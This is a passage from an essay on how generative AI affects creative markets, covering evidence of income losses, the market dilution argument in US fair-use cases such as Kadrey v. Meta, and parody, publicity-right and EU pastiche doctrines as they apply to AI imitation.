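A large increase in new books or music does not necessarily bring a similar increase in audience. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new books on Amazon had roughly tripled since the arrival of language models, while the average new book attracted less interest from readers. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all uploads. It had earlier reported that such tracks drew about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent,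 which usually means bots were playing the songs to collect royalties.

Writers themselves report larger losses. Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), and 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists who have lost money may have been more likely to respond, and it is hard for an author to know why a book sold badly.

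All of this evidence concerns whole trades. An illustrator may lose a commission to a model even if the finished picture looks nothing like her work, because the publisher wanted a dragon and no longer needed anyone to paint it. If she had never drawn anything, the model would be nearly as good and the publisher still wouldn't need an illustrator. Her loss is real, but every illustrator who paints dragons shares it. If the publisher had instead wanted her dragons in particular and got them by typing her name, the loss would depend on the imitation and fall only on her.

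The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. A levy on AI companies, a collective agreement or public funding could help a trade without anyone having to show whose work a picture resembles. A personal claim against the imitator would suit the illustrator whose name the publisher typed. The losses also tend to fall on different people, since a large supply of generic work mostly hurts beginners, while users can ask for an artist's style only if they have heard of her.

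To measure the effect of imitation itself, a study would need to compare the incomes over time of artists whom users often name in their requests and similar artists whom they rarely name. If the often-named artists lost more, that would be evidence that being imitated harmed them personally. They might instead do better, since imitation can work as advertising.

### Market dilution

Courts have addressed the problem of lost trade through copyright law. To decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use, US judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a different purpose or character. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,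 Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he also explained how other authors might win.

Chhabria considered three ways in which the copying could have hurt the authors. Llama might have reproduced their books, but it would not output more than about fifty words of any of them. Meta might have deprived them of licence fees, but he thought that argument circular, because the question before him was whether Meta owed any. Readers might also buy AI-generated books instead of the authors' own, even if the new books copied nothing, which he called market dilution. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is fair use* quotes his statement that language models "enable the rapid generation of countless works that compete with the originals".

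He expected the effect to vary. He thought romances and spy novels were vulnerable and well-known authors much less so, but he worried that a flood of books could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. But the plaintiffs had hardly mentioned dilution and had no evidence to rebut a Meta expert's finding that Llama had not affected their sales. Winters and Mechling (2025) quote his remark that any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have allowed their case to continue.

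Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected this kind of argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He treated the machine like a human learner, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

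Competition alone is lawful, but Chhabria thought dilution could count against Meta because the company had copied whole books without permission and was asking the court to excuse it. That made the consequences of what Meta built with those copies relevant. The US government disagrees. In September 2026 it filed a statement in the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI that called dilution "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The government argues that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training, and that a new work in the same genre isn't the kind of harm copyright prevents.

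Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups on both sides of the case, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned of a flood of AI-generated books built on its members' work. EFF answered that copyright gives Julia Quinn no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her *Bridgerton* books. The briefs Kang describes contain more predictions of lost sales than measurements, and the authors' case against Meta failed because it lacked such measurements.

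Later rulings have not settled the matter. In September 2026 a federal appeals court decided its first case on AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a rival search engine for lawyers. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court was dealing with an actual substitute, because some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross. Ross's software wrote nothing new, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases about books and songs.

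Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that in October a California judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic suggested that lyrics the company's chatbot "mashed up" from several songs might be fair use. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery". *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November, US courts had still not decided the general question of whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

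Even if courts accept the dilution argument, it will be an awkward remedy for someone who objects to imitation. Ten thousand romances in no particular author's style could dilute Quinn's market as much as ten thousand in hers. And if Pryce's imitator had trained its model on a hired mimic's columns instead of her issues, it would have copied nothing of hers that it needed to justify. Dilution might still help a writer whose work a company did copy, because close imitations are the most likely substitutes for her books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers often preferred the fine-tuned imitation, which is the sort of evidence Chhabria said was missing.

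### Parody, transformation and pastiche

The law also allows some imitations that do use protected material. In 1994 the US Supreme Court considered 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", which mocked the original's sentimentality, and held that a commercial parody can be fair use. The court reasoned that a parody has to borrow from its target so the audience knows what it is mocking, whereas someone who borrows only to avoid "the drudgery in working up something fresh" has a much weaker excuse. It added that a parody which destroys demand for the original by ridiculing it does no harm that copyright recognises, because it doesn't replace the original.

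This reasoning does not require a human parodist. A chatbot's spoof of Pryce, in which she calculates the profit on a glass of tap water, could qualify as parody even if it quoted her. The start-up's column would not, because it borrows her manner to do the same job as her newsletter. Parody is a weaker defence in advertising. In *White v. Samsung*, the majority rejected Samsung's claim that its robot was a parody, because the advertisement's main purpose was to sell video recorders.

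US courts use a separate test for free-speech defences to publicity claims. In 2001 the California Supreme Court ruled against Gary Saderup, an artist who sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick act. The court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was raw material for something new or the "very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup's drawing was skilful but literal, so its value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worms.

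Under this test, the closer an imitation is, the less free-speech protection it gets. FIRE thinks OpenAI would have struggled to call its Sky voice transformative if a court had found that it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, because the company had not altered the sound. OpenAI could have argued more persuasively that people value the voice for its conversation, whoever it resembles. Users' control over what the voice talks about would not have helped much, because the appeals courts in the college football cases rejected EA's free-speech defence even though users could alter the athletes in its games. Other US courts ask different questions, such as whether the likeness is artistically relevant to the work, so the same clone could be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

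European copyright law has an exception for pastiche, but until recently the term had no clear definition. In 1997 the German producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" in the song "Nur mir", and the band's founders have been suing ever since. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains how the court defined the word when a German court asked what it means. A pastiche evokes an existing work but is noticeably different from it, and uses some of its protected elements in an artistic dialogue that people can recognise as such. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, a joke or a criticism. Concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify. The court left the German judges to decide whether "Nur mir" qualifies.

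An imitation can be a pastiche even if the imitator didn't intend one, as long as someone who knows the original would recognise it as one. TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* argues that this removes an obstacle for AI, since courts need not ask what a program meant by its output. It suggests that a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt could qualify, but that a passage a model has memorised, or a generic fantasy landscape that alludes to no particular work, would not. Large-scale sales that replace the original could also fall outside the exception, because EU law separately forbids exceptions that interfere with a work's normal exploitation. British law has a similar exception, but British courts don't have to follow the ruling.

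An imitation of style alone may not need the exception, because copyright doesn't protect style. The exception matters when the imitation also borrows something protected, like Pryce's phrases or the crime novelist's one-legged gull. The imitator then benefits if readers recognise the source. Under the American right of publicity, however, the person imitated has to prove that recognition as part of their claim. A company that sold the same openly labelled imitation in both Europe and California could therefore find that the recognition it relies on in Europe helps the claim against it in California.
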